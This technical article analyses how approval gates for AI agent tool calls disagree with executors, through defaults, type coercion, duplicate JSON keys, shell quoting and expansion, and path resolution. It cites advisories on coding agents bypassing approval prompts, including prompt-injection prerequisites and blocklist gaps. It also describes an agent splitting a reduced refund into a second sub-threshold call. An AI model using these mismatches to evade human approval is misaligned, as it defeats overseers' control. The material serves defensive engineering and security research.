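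All 12 cases without an intervening change broke the binding. Of the five with a change, three broke a premise, one broke the grant and one broke the binding. Santos-Grueiro counts 14 fixes that check something every policy should require, such as whether the approval is still in force or whether the request matches it. The other three check a premise that somebody has to declare: the contents of a script, the program a command name refers to, or where a directory link leads.

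Comparing the full approved and executed requests would therefore have caught many of these flaws, if the requests included more than the command text. Several of the OpenClaw flaws arose because an approval did not record the directory, the node or the environment settings. Each fix added a check for one of these. OpenClaw fixed one flaw involving the working directory in version 2026.2.25 and another in 2026.8.1.

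Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, which may reflect how many advisories its developers publish as much as how often its approvals fail. Advisories also cover only flaws that somebody found, reported and fixed. Santos-Grueiro therefore infers no failure rate from them, and the split of 12 to 5 doesn't establish that mismatches present from the start are more common in practice. The split also excludes parsing errors, in which a gate and a shell parse the same command differently. Those mismatches exist before anyone approves the command, so including those advisories would probably have raised the 12.

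## How do defaults and type conversions make the gate and the executor read different arguments?

The 40-euro refund was an easy case. A call is harder to check when it leaves out an argument, gives one in an unexpected type, or depends on something it doesn't contain, such as the currency. The gate predicate and the executor then each have to work out the value, and nothing ensures that they arrive at the same one.

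### Three refunds that nobody reviews

A wholesaler of machine parts has a similar refund tool and a rule that a person must approve any refund above 10,000 dollars. Both `amount` and `currency` are optional. If the amount is missing, the `refund` function refunds the whole order. If the currency is missing, it uses the one the customer paid in. The example is invented and assumes a rate of 1.25 dollars to the pound, but ordinary code makes each of these mistakes.

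| Raw arguments | What the predicate reads | Decision | What the executor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"order": "B1"}` | 0, the predicate's own default | Run without asking | Refunds the whole order, 18,400 dollars |
| `{"order": "B2", "amount": "12,500"}` | NaN, "not a number" | Run without asking | Removes the comma and refunds 12,500 dollars |
| `{"order": "B3", "amount": 9500}` | 9,500 dollars | Run without asking | Refunds 9,500 pounds, worth 11,875 dollars |

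All three refunds are above the limit, and together they pay out 42,775 dollars without review.

The predicate for order B1 is the Python expression `args.get("amount", 0) > 10_000`. The `get` function returns its second value, here 0, when the field is missing. Programmers supply this default so that a missing field doesn't crash the program. The gate therefore reads a missing amount as 0, while the executor reads it as the largest refund the order allows.

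The same line appears in Flow AI's *Approvals*, a guide to a framework for building agents, as a sample predicate for a tool that posts journal entries. The sample's schema lists the amount as a decimal number. If the framework rejects calls without one before the predicate runs, the fallback to 0 has no effect. The guide doesn't specify which arguments the predicate receives, so the sample doesn't show a bug in Flow AI.

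*Tools*, from the unofficial Go library openai-agents-go, has a similar sample. Its predicate reads the amount as a decimal number without checking whether the conversion failed, so Go supplies 0 if the amount is missing or arrives as text. A transfer of any size gets past the sample's limit of 1,000 if its amount is in quotation marks, unless something earlier rejects the call.

For order B2, the predicate is the JavaScript expression `args.amount > 10000`. JavaScript converts text to a number before comparing it with one, but text with a comma, such as "12,500", becomes NaN. `NaN > 10000` is false, so no one is asked to approve the order. The executor reads the same text as 12500 because its author expected people to type commas and wrote code to remove them. A developer who tests the rule with "12500" will conclude that it handles text, because text without a comma converts correctly and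 triggers an approval request.

A schema that declares the amount as a number would stop this call, but only if something checks the call against the schema. Text gets through if there is no such check, or if the developer deliberately declared the field as text to accept whatever customers write.

In order B3 the amount is a proper number and both sides read 9,500, but in different currencies. The gate treats it as dollars, the currency of the company's accounts, while the refund function treats it as the currency of the customer's card statement. An instruction to the model can also lose the currency. Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools*, a guide to its Agent Development Kit (ADK), includes a sample finance assistant whose prompt tells the model to ignore a currency symbol and pass only the number. That is harmless in a company that works in one currency, but with customers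 in two countries it would turn a request for £9,500 into the third call.

### Parsing once

The remedy is to interpret the call in one place, before the gate, and give the result to everything that follows. For the wholesaler, that means one function that parses the text, rejects the wrong types, looks up the order, and settles the amount and the currency. The result is a typed value that no later code can change:

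```python
call = resolve_refund(raw_text, orders, rates)
if call.value_in_dollars > 10_000:
    wait_for_person(call)   # stops here unless a person approves
refund(call)                # has no defaults of its own
```

Here are the same calls again:

| Raw arguments | The one resolved value | Decision | What the executor does if a person approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| `{"order": "B1"}` | 18,400 USD on order B1 | Ask a person | Refunds 18,400 dollars |
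| `{"order": "B2", "amount": "12,500"}` | None: the function rejects the text and the model sends 12500 instead, which gives 12,500 USD | Ask a person | Refunds 12,500 dollars |
| `{"order": "B3", "amount": 9500}` | 9,500 GBP on order B3, worth 11,875 USD | Ask a person | Refunds 9,500 pounds |

The function could remove the comma from "12,500", but the gate and the executor might then agree on the wrong amount, because in much of Europe a comma marks the decimals and "12,500" means twelve and a half. Rejecting the text instead takes one more request to the model. ADK already handles missing arguments similarly. According to Google's *Function tools*, if the model leaves out a required argument, ADK returns an error that prompts it to correct the call.

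Checking types alone would have fixed only order B2. The calls for B1 and B3 are valid under the schema because both missing fields are optional. Their defaults are set inside the `refund` function, where no validation library can detect them. A framework can't show approvers these defaults either. UK AISI's Inspect shows its approvers the defaults from a tool's data models, but if the declared default is "no amount" and the function later replaces that with the order total, the approvers see no amount. The developer has to move the lookup out of the function and run it before the gate.

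A simpler fix is to make both fields required. The model then has to write out 18,400 and USD, so the predicate can check both values. *Tool Approval*, in the documentation for the database platform Convex, has a sample transfer tool with a required numeric amount and a predicate that requires approval for anything over 100. The model may invent a value for a required field, such as the currency, but that value is at least visible to the gate and the reviewer.

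The resolved value has to be immutable because Python and JavaScript normally pass objects by reference, so a predicate that changes a field also changes what the executor receives. The usual ways of freezing an object in both languages protect only its outermost fields, so a list inside a frozen object can still change. Inspect enforces immutability by refusing to run a call that an approver has altered in place and then approved. To change a call, an approver has to return a new one, marked as modified.

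Even if arguments are converted only once, a call that waits for a person has to be stored as text that reproduces the value exactly. Some types don't allow this. A password field, for instance, may be written out as asterisks. Inspect converts the arguments to JSON and back before it asks for approval, and treats the call as an error if either the value or the JSON changes.

If the executor's request leaves out the amount or the currency, the payment service may also apply its own default, so the executor should send every field of the resolved value.

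### Where the two readings come from

In JSON Schema, the usual language for describing a tool's arguments, the `default` keyword is an annotation, meaning information for people and tools. The specification doesn't require validators to insert the default value, though many developers assume they do. Python's `jsonschema` library doesn't insert defaults, and the JavaScript validator Ajv does so only if the developer turns that option on. Pydantic for Python and Zod for TypeScript do insert them, because in those libraries the default belongs to the program's own data model. Suppose a tool's author generates a schema from a Pydantic model, and the gate checks calls against that schema with `jsonschema`. If a call omits a currency that has a default, the executor runs with the default currency, but the gate checks the call without one.

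#### Null and missing

In OpenAI's strict mode, an unused optional field arrives as `null` instead of being absent. Many tools treat this as a missing field, but the gate's code may not. Suppose the gate checks whether an amount exceeds 10,000. In Python, `args.get("amount", 0)` returns 0 only if the field is absent. If the field is `null`, it returns `None`, and comparing `None` with 10,000 raises an error. JavaScript converts `null` to 0 in the comparison, so the check returns false without an error. Default values in JavaScript function arguments and Zod's defaults replace only missing values, not `null`. Turning on strict mode can therefore change how the gate handles a call whose meaning has stayed the same.

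The predicate and the executor can receive the same value and still interpret it differently. Google's TypeScript sample declares its amount with `z.coerce.number()`, which makes Zod convert the input to a number by JavaScript's own rules. Those rules turn both `null` and empty text into 0, so the predicate and the executor both receive 0. But JavaScript programmers often write `amount || order.total` to mean "the amount, or the order total if there isn't one", and that expression also uses the order total when the amount is 0. If the executor contained that expression, the predicate would check a refund of 0 and the executor would refund the whole order. Google's sample has no such fallback, and it requires confirmation for every amount.

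#### Duplicate and unknown keys

The JSON standard, RFC 8259, says that the names in an object should be unique, but it doesn't forbid duplicates and warns that software handles them unpredictably. The standard parsers in Python and JavaScript keep the last value. Others keep the first, report an error or return both. If a call contains `amount` twice, first as 40 and then as 18,400, a gate whose parser keeps the first value lets it through as a refund of 40, and an executor in Python refunds 18,400. Go's long-standing standard parser ignores case when it matches names to fields, so an executor in Go can read `Amount` as the amount, while a gate in Python finds an unknown field and no amount.

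Validation tools also differ in how they handle fields that the schema doesn't mention. By default, JSON Schema permits them, Zod removes them, and Pydantic ignores them. Removing or ignoring them is safe if the executor gets the cleaned object. It is unsafe if the gate and the reviewer see the cleaned object while the executor forwards the original to a service that acts on the extra field, such as a field that redirects the refund to another account. Rejecting unknown fields causes little disruption when the caller is a model, since it can read the error and try again.

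#### Large numbers

JavaScript's ordinary number type is exact for whole numbers only up to 2⁵³, about 9 quadrillion, while Python's integers have no such limit. Identifiers can exceed that limit, though refund amounts don't. JavaScript reads 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992, so a gate in JavaScript could check the account ending in 992 while an executor in Python pays the one ending in 993. The sample order-cancelling tool in OpenAI's JavaScript guide declares the order identifier as a number, which is fine for short identifiers. Sending identifiers as text avoids the problem.

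#### Conversions that run twice

If two parts of a program both use a schema to convert the same value, such as text into a web address object, the second receives the converted value instead of the original text. A pull request by MaxwellCalkin (2026), an account that identifies itself as an AI, describes this bug in Effect, a TypeScript library. In one configuration, Effect's AI toolkit decoded a tool's parameters, then did so again when the developer's program called the tool. The second decoding failed for schemas that turn text into a number or a web address. The proposed fix keeps the arguments as raw JSON until the tool's handler decodes them.

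Converting an argument twice does more damage when the second conversion succeeds, because it produces no visible error as Effect's did. If the wholesaler's schema converted dollars to cents, the first pass would turn 40 dollars into 4,000 cents, and the second would turn that into 400,000 cents, or 4,000 dollars. AI SDK's check on resumption avoids this by starting again from the model's original input. If a stored conversation lacks that input, AI SDK applies the schema to the approved value and rejects the call if the value changes.

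#### Text that one side tidies up

Normalisation rewrites an input into a standard form, for example by trimming spaces or converting capitals to lowercase. It creates a mismatch if only the gate or only the executor does it. A sample in OpenAI's JavaScript guide requires approval for a weather lookup if the location exactly matches "San Francisco". A request for "San Francisco, CA" would run without approval, although a weather service would probably treat it as the same city. Skipping approval is harmless here, but a rule about a blocked customer or country would fail in the same way.

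OpenClaw had a security flaw because its gate trimmed the spaces around each part of a command to produce the text that identified it as approved, while its executor used the untrimmed parts. According to GitLab's *GHSA-hwpq-rrpf-pgcq* (2026), a program name ending in a space could make OpenClaw run a different program from the one the approver saw.

Another OpenClaw flaw came from storing the same fact twice. A request to run a command carried it both as one line of text and as a list of separate parts. As Sonatype's *CVE-2026-26325* describes, the gate could evaluate one command while the executor ran another. The flaw affected only installations that ran commands on connected machines, used an allowlist, and asked a person about anything not on it. Since version 2026.2.14, OpenClaw has required the two fields to agree, and checks this both where the request enters and on the machine that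 runs it. Deriving one field from the other would have left nothing to compare. (A shell or file system adds readings of its own, even when both sides start from the same text.)

Rules that match arguments against patterns also depend on how a value is written. In Inspect, a rule for the number 10 doesn't match 10.0, and whether a rule for a nested object matches depends on the order in which the model wrote the keys. A rule matches only if the call includes every argument the rule names, and bridged agents' arguments reach Inspect without defaults. Suppose a policy requires a person to approve refunds in GBP and approves all other calls automatically. If a bridged agent leaves out the currency, the first rule doesn't match and the refund runs. Without the second rule, Inspect would reject the call, as it does any call that no rule covers.

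Published reports of gates that misread a plain argument, such as an amount or a currency, seem rare. Both OpenClaw flaws involve commands, and the Effect bug made calls fail without letting any past a gate. The scarcity of reports may reflect who writes the code more than how often it fails. A refund rule is usually a few lines in one company's private program, and a company that finds a mistake in it fixes it without publishing an advisory. A wrongly approved refund also looks normal afterwards, because the payment service did what the executor requested.

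### Predicates that fail open

Some of these mismatches raise an error inside the predicate, which gives the gate a chance to stop the call. Code like this throws the chance away:

```python
def needs_approval(args):
    try:
        return float(args["amount"]) > 10_000
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The author wanted to keep a malformed call from crashing the agent. Order B1 has no amount, order B2 has text with a comma that Python can't convert, and a `null` has nothing to convert. Each raises an error, so the function returns `False`, which means no approval is needed. The predicate therefore fails open whenever it can't read the amount as a number. Returning `True` in the last line makes it fail closed, so a person sees all three calls. This doesn't help with order B3, because 9,500 converts without an error.

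In JavaScript, comparing a missing or unreadable amount with 10,000 returns false without raising an error, so catching errors differently wouldn't help. The result depends on how the author writes the test. The original predicate requires approval only if the amount is above 10,000, so a call with a missing or unreadable amount runs without approval. A safer predicate lets a call run without approval only if the amount is 10,000 or less. A missing amount and `NaN` both fail that test, so those calls go to a person. A `null` amount still passes, because JavaScript converts it to 0, so the predicate also has to check that the amount is a number.

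A sample from LangChain, which publishes a widely used framework for building agents, happens to have the safe form. Its predicate pauses writes to files outside a workspace directory. It reads a missing path as empty text, much as Flow AI's sample reads a missing amount as 0. But it asks about every path that doesn't start with the workspace's name, and empty text doesn't, so the call should pause. The earlier sample from OpenAI's Python guide, which looks for the word "refund" in an email's subject, has the form that fails open: an email without a subject goes out unreviewed. (Comparing the start of a path is a weak check for other reasons.)

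Frameworks add defaults of their own. In AI SDK, if a policy function returns nothing, the tool runs without approval. A JavaScript function returns nothing when it reaches its end without a `return` statement, so the tool also runs without approval in any case the policy doesn't cover. A developer can prevent this by making the function request approval on its last line.

Flow AI's framework has a general approval setting for all tools and a specific setting for each tool, which overrides the general one. Tools written in Python start with a specific setting of "never". If a developer changes the general setting to "always", those tools still run without approval until someone changes each one or overrides its setting for the agent. The guide documents this, but a developer may still expect "always" to apply to every tool. A program could check for the problem at start-up by listing every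 tool whose setting is looser than the general one.

### What frameworks pass to the predicate

Most of the frameworks documented here give the predicate parsed arguments, so it doesn't have to interpret the model's text. Fewer specify whether those arguments have also been validated against the schema and given their defaults. Even within Google's kit, the editions can differ. The TypeScript edition evaluates the predicate "against the validated arguments", according to Google's *ADK for TypeScript*, and the predicate in the Go sample receives a typed record. In the Kotlin sample in Google's *FunctionTool*, the predicate receives a plain collection of names and values and has to treat the amount as an integer itself. This raises an error if the amount is missing or is a decimal, and the surrounding code determines whether the gate then fails open or closed. In Go, an ordinary number field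 is 0 when the caller leaves it out, so even with a typed record the predicate can't distinguish a missing amount from a zero unless the library rejects the call first.

Pydantic's *Deferred Tools*, the guide for an agent framework from the makers of the validation library, puts a conditional check inside the tool function. The function inspects its arguments and raises an approval request if they require one. The check and the action then use the same variables, so no conversion can occur between them. Google's TypeScript and Java samples do this too. But every tool's author has to write the check and put it before any line that has side effects.

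The frameworks also differ in what happens when a reviewer changes the arguments. LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop* guide covers this, as does TanStack's *Tool Approval* guide for a set of TypeScript libraries.

| Framework | What the predicate reads | What happens to changed arguments |
|---|---|---|
| AI SDK | Typed input, after the schema | On resumption, the library checks the input against the schema and runs the policy again |
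| UK AISI's Inspect | Converted arguments with data-model defaults, for its own tools | They must be complete and convert back exactly, or the call doesn't run |
| Pydantic AI | Validated arguments, inside the tool function | The sample check is skipped because the call already counts as approved |
| LangChain | The call's arguments; the guide doesn't specify whether defaults are filled in | In per-call mode, a schema check, except for tools defined by a raw JSON schema; the guide doesn't mention running the predicate on them |
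| TanStack | Nothing: the guide shows only a fixed flag | A schema check just before the tool runs |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Parsed arguments; the guides don't specify whether defaults are filled in | The guide describes only approval and rejection |

### Arguments edited after the check

A schema check on edited arguments catches values of the wrong type, but it can't enforce the wholesaler's limit. If a reviewer changes 12,500 to 125,000, the edit passes the check because the new amount is still a valid number.

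If any reviewer may approve any amount, the predicate doesn't need to run again after the edit, because its purpose was to decide whether a person should look at the call, and a person has just typed the new value. That reasoning fails if the rules forbid some refunds altogether, if larger refunds need a more senior reviewer, or if the editor is a program. Running the predicate again takes little compute, and if the edited call needs approval, it can go to someone with the authority to approve it.

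Google's sample for time-off requests limits the edit without rerunning a rule. A manager enters the number of days to approve, and the tool takes the smaller of that number and the number the employee asked for. With this limit, the employee in AWS's leave example who changed 3 days to 100 would still have got 3. Taking the smaller value works for days and amounts, but not for a recipient or a file path.

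An edit can also leave out a field, which the executor then fills with a default. In TanStack, the edited arguments replace the originals, so a reviewer's program has to send every field, even unchanged ones. Suppose the original call was for 12,500 dollars, and the program sends back the order and a corrected amount of 9,500 but omits the optional currency. The arguments still pass the schema. If the customer paid in pounds, the executor defaults to pounds and issues a refund worth 11,875 dollars. Inspect rejects an edit that omits a field with a default. Only programs can edit arguments in Inspect, because human operators have no way to enter changes there.

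LangChain warns that if a reviewer changes the arguments significantly, the model may rethink its approach and run the tool more than once. For example, if a reviewer cuts a refund from 12,500 to 2,500 dollars, the model may request the remaining 10,000 in a separate call. That call isn't above the 10,000-dollar approval threshold, so it would run without a prompt. By default, LangChain adds a note to the result that a reviewer replaced the call, which should make a second request less likely. Checking the running total of refunds against the threshold would ensure that the second call also needs approval.

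LangChain runs the predicate again when the agent resumes. If the predicate now returns false, meaning that no approval is needed, the framework ignores the reviewer's answer and runs the tool, even if the answer was a rejection. LangChain therefore requires the predicate to return the same result for the same call, but a currency conversion can break that requirement. Suppose a wholesaler's agent requests a refund of 8,100 pounds on Monday, when the exchange rate is 1.25. The refund is worth 10,125 dollars, so the gate asks a reviewer, who rejects it. If the rate has fallen to 1.23 when the agent resumes, the refund is worth 9,963 dollars, the predicate returns false, and the wholesaler pays the rejected refund. Storing the dollar value with the call, as with the resolved value above, keeps the result the same.

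Programs can edit calls through hooks, which are scripts that a product runs at fixed points, such as just before a tool call. An example hook in the Claude Code documentation reads the call as JSON and refuses it if it finds a dangerous command. Some hooks can also return changed arguments, which the executor then has to use. In a forum post titled *preToolUse hook updated_input silently discarded for Write tool (file creation/edit)*, a Cursor user reported that this didn't happen. The hook rewrote the text of a new file, and Cursor logged the rewrite as received but saved the original text. If a company used such a hook to remove passwords from files, its log would show clean text while the files still contained the passwords. This is one user's account, though it refers to similar reports about two other parts of Cursor.

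In Anthropic's Python library for Claude Code, approving a call without editing it could change its arguments. A developer can supply a function that allows or denies each call and may return new arguments. When the function allowed a call without returning any, the library still sent a field for changed arguments. Tools connected through MCP then received an empty set of arguments instead of the ones Claude had written. Many tools would reject an empty call, but a tool whose arguments are all optional would run with its defaults. The fix leaves the field out unless the developer's function sets it.

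AI SDK had a more serious gap in how it rebuilt pending calls from the history in the user's browser. According to Vercel's *ai@6.0.202* release notes, the library used to run the rebuilt call without rechecking its arguments against the schema or whether the tool needed approval. Someone who controlled the browser could forge an approved call with arguments they chose. The library now does both checks, but they still can't detect a forged approval for a call that fits the schema. Rerunning the policy only shows that the call needs a person's approval, and the browser has already supplied one. The optional signature lets the library detect the forgery.

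## Why do checks on commands and file paths disagree with the shell and the file system?

A shell command reaches the gate as a single string, such as `cat report.txt`. The gate uses its own pattern or parser to work out which program the string will start and what that program will do. If the command passes, the gate hands the original string to a shell such as Bash, which interprets commands by much fuller rules. This can cause a parsing mismatch, a gate-executor mismatch in which two programs read the same text differently.

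Li (2026), in *ParseGap*, counted 171 public advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about coding agents that ran shell commands without the approval they needed. OpenClaw accounts for 113 of them, and ten other products, including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, account for the other 58. Li also examined eight coding agents and found the same design in all of them. For a command string s, the gate computes

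decision = rules(parse(s))

and if the decision is "allow", the shell receives s, not parse(s). The gate discards its own parse once it has decided, so an error in the parse changes the decision without changing what runs.

### How two programs read one string

Suppose a company lets an agent print files from a shared folder with `cat`, but a person must approve any command that prints `salaries 2026.txt`. The gate splits each command at the spaces and compares every piece with that name. The agent requests this:

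`cat "salaries 2026.txt"`

The gate gets three pieces: `cat`, `"salaries` and `2026.txt"`. None of them matches the restricted name, so the command runs without a prompt. The shell treats the quotation marks as grouping, removes them, and gives `cat` a single argument, the restricted name `salaries 2026.txt`. The agent used quotation marks because they are the normal way to write a file name that contains a space, not to evade the check.

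A better splitter, such as Python's `shlex`, handles the quotation marks correctly and returns the right two words. But the shell also performs expansion, replacing parts of a command with other text before it starts the program. In `cat sal*`, the shell replaces `sal*` with the names of all files that begin with "sal", while `shlex` leaves it unchanged. To predict the result, the gate would need a list of the existing files. It would also need the values of any variables, which are set elsewhere, and the output of any nested commands, which have to run first.

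The rules also vary between shells. OSV's *CVE-2025-65946* (2025) describes a flaw in Roo Code, a coding agent that works inside a code editor. An error in how Roo Code validated commands for zsh, the default shell on Macs, let it run commands that matched nothing on its allowlist. Version 3.26.7 fixed the error.

After the shell has finished, the program interprets its arguments by its own rules. Suppose a program called `report` produces whichever report its first plain argument names, and the gate allows only the summary report without a prompt. The agent requests `report -v payroll summary`. The option `-v` only turns on detailed output, so the program produces the payroll report and uses "summary" as its title. But the gate's author assumed that `-v` takes a value, so the gate treats "payroll" as that value and "summary" as the report, and allows the command without a prompt.

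Options can also have several spellings. Many programs accept `--out` for `--output`, and many let users combine one-letter options, so that `-vo` means `-v` and `-o`. A gate that searches the command text for `--output` misses both `--out` and `-vo`.

Even if the gate splits a command correctly, it may not account for what an argument does. `uniq` removes repeated lines from a file and is on many lists of read-only commands, but it writes its output to a second file if the command names one. Li used programs on such a list to assemble 55 commands that each wrote a file or started another program. The eight coding agents' gates each let through between 9 and 47 of these commands.

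### How a path leaves its folder

File paths raise the same problem. Suppose an agent is allowed to write under `projects/shop/`, and it asks to write to `projects/shop/../payroll/may.csv`. The two dots mean "the folder above", so the path starts in the allowed folder but leads to `projects/payroll/may.csv`. A check that compares only the start of the text lets the write through. The LangChain sample that checks whether a path starts with the workspace's name has this weakness, unless something else resolves the path first.

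The usual remedy is lexical normalisation, which cancels each pair of dots against the folder before it, using only the text. The gate then compares the shortened path with the allowed folder, but it can wrongly accept a path if it only checks how the text starts. The text `/work/shop-old/may.csv` starts with `/work/shop`, although `shop-old` is a different folder. Comparing paths one folder at a time avoids this error. According to GitLab's *CVE-2025-54794* (2025), Claude Code once matched the start of the path instead of comparing canonical paths, so the agent could reach files outside its working directory. An attacker needed a folder whose name began with the working directory's name, and a way to put untrusted content in front of the agent. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.2.111.

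Lexical normalisation doesn't read the file system, so it gives the wrong answer if a folder in the path is a symbolic link, which is a pointer to another folder. It also needs the right starting folder. If a command first moves to another folder and then writes to `may.csv`, a gate that resolves the name from the original folder checks the wrong file. Ecosyste.ms' *Security Advisories for @anthropic-ai/claude-code in npm* lists a case in which changing folders bypassed Claude Code's write protection.

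The shell and the gate's programming language may also resolve a path differently. In a shell, `~/notes.txt` is a file in the user's home directory. Python's ordinary path functions treat `~` as a folder name, so a gate written in Python may resolve the path to a file inside the project and approve a write that the shell then makes in the home directory.

A rule that restricts a folder by name can also miss a request that spells the name with different letter case or a differently encoded accent. `Payroll` and `payroll` are normally the same folder on a Mac or a Windows machine, but two different folders on Linux. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, has two ways to write "é": as one character, or as "e" followed by a separate accent. The two look identical on screen. Macs treat them as the same file name, while Linux generally treats them as different names.

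The gate could convert every name to lower case and one Unicode form, but it would have to follow the same conversion rules as the file system. For existing files, a more reliable method is to check with the operating system whether two paths lead to the same file, as Python's `os.path.samefile` does. A file that doesn't exist yet can't be compared this way, so the gate has to check the folder that will contain it.

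### What the advisories record

Four of Anthropic's short advisories for Claude Code concern commands that ran without the approval prompt they should have triggered (OSV's *GHSA-x56v-x2h6-7j34*, 2025; GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764*, 2025, *CVE-2025-66032*, 2025, and *CVE-2026-24887*, 2026). Each attributes the flaw to an error in parsing commands and lists untrusted content in the context window, the text that the model is working from, as a requirement for reliable exploitation. The attacker needs this content to plant instructions that lead the agent to issue an unusual command.

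Two more cases come from October 2026. According to Mistral's advisory for its coding agent Vibe, as reported in *Coding-Agenten* (Cornelißen, 2026), the gate parses a command without running it, so it misses a nested command that appears only when Bash expands a variable. Roo Code's gate removes redirections, the parts of a command that send output to a file, before it compares the rest with its lists. Its pattern for finding redirections is too broad, so the gate and Bash can treat different words as the command. CraftedSignal, a site that collects advisories, locates the error in `getCommandDecision()`.

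| Flaw | Component | Kind of disagreement | Fixed in | Did untrusted content have to reach the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-54795 | Claude Code's check on the `echo` command | Command parsing, with no further detail | 1.0.20 | Yes, for reliable use |
| CVE-2025-58764 | Claude Code's check on the search program `rg` | Command parsing, with no further detail | 1.0.105 | Yes, for reliable use |
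| CVE-2025-66032 | Claude Code's check for read-only commands | A shell variable and short options | 1.0.93 | Yes, for reliable use |
| CVE-2026-24887 | Claude Code's check on the `find` command | Command parsing, with no further detail | 2.0.72 | Yes, for reliable use |
| CVE-2026-109429 | Mistral Vibe's command classifier | Expansion when the command runs | 2.25.4 | Cornelißen doesn't specify |
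| CVE-2026-110202 | Roo Code's automatic approval | Redirection | No fix; affects all versions up to 3.54.0 | A file in the repository is one route; automatic approval must be on |

Roo Code's developers archived the project in May 2026, so it will probably never get a fix. People can still install it, and researchers continue to find similar flaws. VulnCheck's *Roo-Code 3.54.0 Auto-Approve Bypass via Shell Parser Word-Boundary Mismatch* describes a flaw in which the gate and Bash treat different points as the start of a comment. NVD's *CVE-2026-63108 Detail*, from the US government's vulnerability database, describes a gate that replaces variables with placeholders before it looks for nested commands, and so misses a command nested inside a variable.

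*Pwning Claude Code in 8 Different Ways* (RyotaK, 2026), by the security engineer who reported CVE-2025-66032, gives a fuller account than the advisory. It describes eight methods, including abbreviated options and an option that the gate wrongly assumed to take a value. The eighth used a Bash feature that reinterprets the text stored in a variable when the command runs, running any command inside it.

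The same feature also caused flaws in GitHub's Copilot CLI and Mistral Vibe. Copilot CLI classified such commands as read-only until version 0.0.423, according to *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. Mistral fixed the Vibe flaw in September 2026, eight months after RyotaK published the method. Each company writes its own check for the same shell, so a correction in one product doesn't reach the others.

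Fixed versions can also contain new disagreements. In November 2026, Li found a different error in Mistral Vibe 3.1.4, which was released after the corrected version. In some two-line inputs, Vibe's open-source parser, tree-sitter-bash, treats the command on the second line as an argument of the first. The gate then finds one harmless command, but Bash runs two. Google's Gemini CLI uses the same parser and has the same error. Li reported the error to the developers and withheld the exact text that triggers it.

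Li also ran seven of the agents under restriction rules, with two models controlling them. A forbidden effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with one model and 24 of 33 with the other. When it didn't occur, it was usually because the model declined to issue the command. Li's prompts asked for the commands directly, so the trials show that the gates can fail in real use but not how often an attacker would succeed.

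### Lists of what to permit

Li traces this kind of failure to three fields of security research that long predate coding agents. In network intrusion detection, a monitor could assemble the pieces of a message differently from the computer that received it, and so miss an attack. In HTTP request smuggling, two web servers disagree about where one request ends and the next begins. The third field, language-theoretic security or LangSec, treats the set of valid inputs as a formal language. It holds that a program should check that the whole input belongs to that language before acting on any part of it, and that the language should be simple enough to make this check possible. Bash is not simple enough, so most of the remedies either permit only a small part of it or avoid it altogether.

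A blocklist accepts everything in the shell language except the parts it lists as dangerous. *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes a public software project whose blocklist stops six commands, including `cat` and `grep`, from printing files that hold settings and passwords. Programs for copying or comparing files can also print them, but the list omits those programs.

Chen and Lin collected 1,709 lists of blocked commands from GitHub. They had a language model propose other commands with the same effect as a blocked one, then ran the proposals in a sandbox to confirm them. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists left out at least one equivalent command, and completing a list would take 217 additional commands on average. Some of the missing commands are little known. Others have ordinary uses, so the people who wrote the lists had left them out on purpose.

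These figures assume that the gate matches every entry perfectly, so parsing mismatches would raise them. But Chen and Lin inferred each list's aim from the commands it blocked, and some of the people who wrote the lists may only have wanted to prevent common accidents.

The companies' own blocklists also have gaps. Claude Code's auto mode has a list of commands that standing rules cannot exempt from review. Chen and Lin found that `awk`, a text-processing language that can start a shell, was missing from the list, and they reported this to Anthropic.

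After RyotaK's report, Anthropic replaced its blocklist of dangerous arguments with an allowlist. The list has to cover arguments as well as program names, because `uniq` writes its output to a second file name if given one. A complete entry lists the permitted options, which of them take a value, and how many file names may follow. The entry for `uniq` would permit one file name, so a command with two would need a person's approval.

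Li built an experimental gate, ShellPlan, with entries of this kind for 20 common programs. It let through none of the 55 commands with risky arguments, while an earlier version without the entries let through 32. Mistral Vibe is less strict. It has handwritten guards against dangerous arguments for 15 programs, and it let through 20 of the commands.

Li also tested the gates on 161 harmless read-only commands and on 316 commands that weren't read-only. The table covers ShellPlan and the seven products that Li could configure with a comparable policy:

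| Gate | Harmless commands stopped, of 161 | Commands that weren't read-only let through, of 316 | Risky arguments let through, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 3 | 53 | 47 |
| OpenCode | 4 | 48 | 41 |
| Roo Code | 4 | 12 | 41 |
| Gemini CLI | 6 | 39 | 41 |
| ShellPlan | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Continue | 18 | 18 | 9 |
| Mistral Vibe | 28 | 2 | 20 |
| Codex | 37 | 2 | 39 |

Codex stopped more harmless commands than any other gate but still let through 39 of the 55 commands with risky arguments, so a gate can prompt often without interpreting the arguments correctly. ShellPlan had the best overall results, but Li designed both ShellPlan and the tests.

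Writing the entries also takes a lot of work. Li's first audit found nine options for which the entries were wrong about whether the next word was the option's value, the same mistake as in the payroll example. The first two audits together found 14 security flaws in ShellPlan itself. The entries also have to match the installed version of each program, because the same program can have different options on Linux and on a Mac.

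### Running the program without a shell

A developer can avoid the shell's rules by not using a shell. Most programming languages can start a program from an argument array, a list in which the program's name and each argument are separate items:

```python
subprocess.run('cat "salaries 2026.txt"', shell=True)  # a shell splits the text
subprocess.run(["cat", "salaries 2026.txt"])           # the list is already split
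```

With the second form, the gate and the program receive the same two items. A `*` or a quotation mark in an argument is just a character, because no shell is there to expand or remove it. (On Windows, the system joins the items into one string again, and each program splits it by its own rules.)

Passing arguments as an array doesn't change how the program interprets them. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents* (2025) describes how Trail of Bits, a security company, got three popular agents to run code of its choice without approval. Most of the systems it had examined already ran commands without a shell, but the arguments were still a weakness because the gates checked the program's name and not all of its options.

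A value that begins with a hyphen can turn into an option even if the developer meant it as plain text. If a user asks an agent to search a file for the text "-v", the program `grep` treats it as an option that reverses the search. Many programs accept a separate item, `--`, to mark the end of the options:

```python
subprocess.run(["grep", "--", text, "notes.txt"])
```

The program then treats everything after the marker as plain text. Not all programs follow this convention, so the developer has to check each one or reject values that begin with a hyphen.

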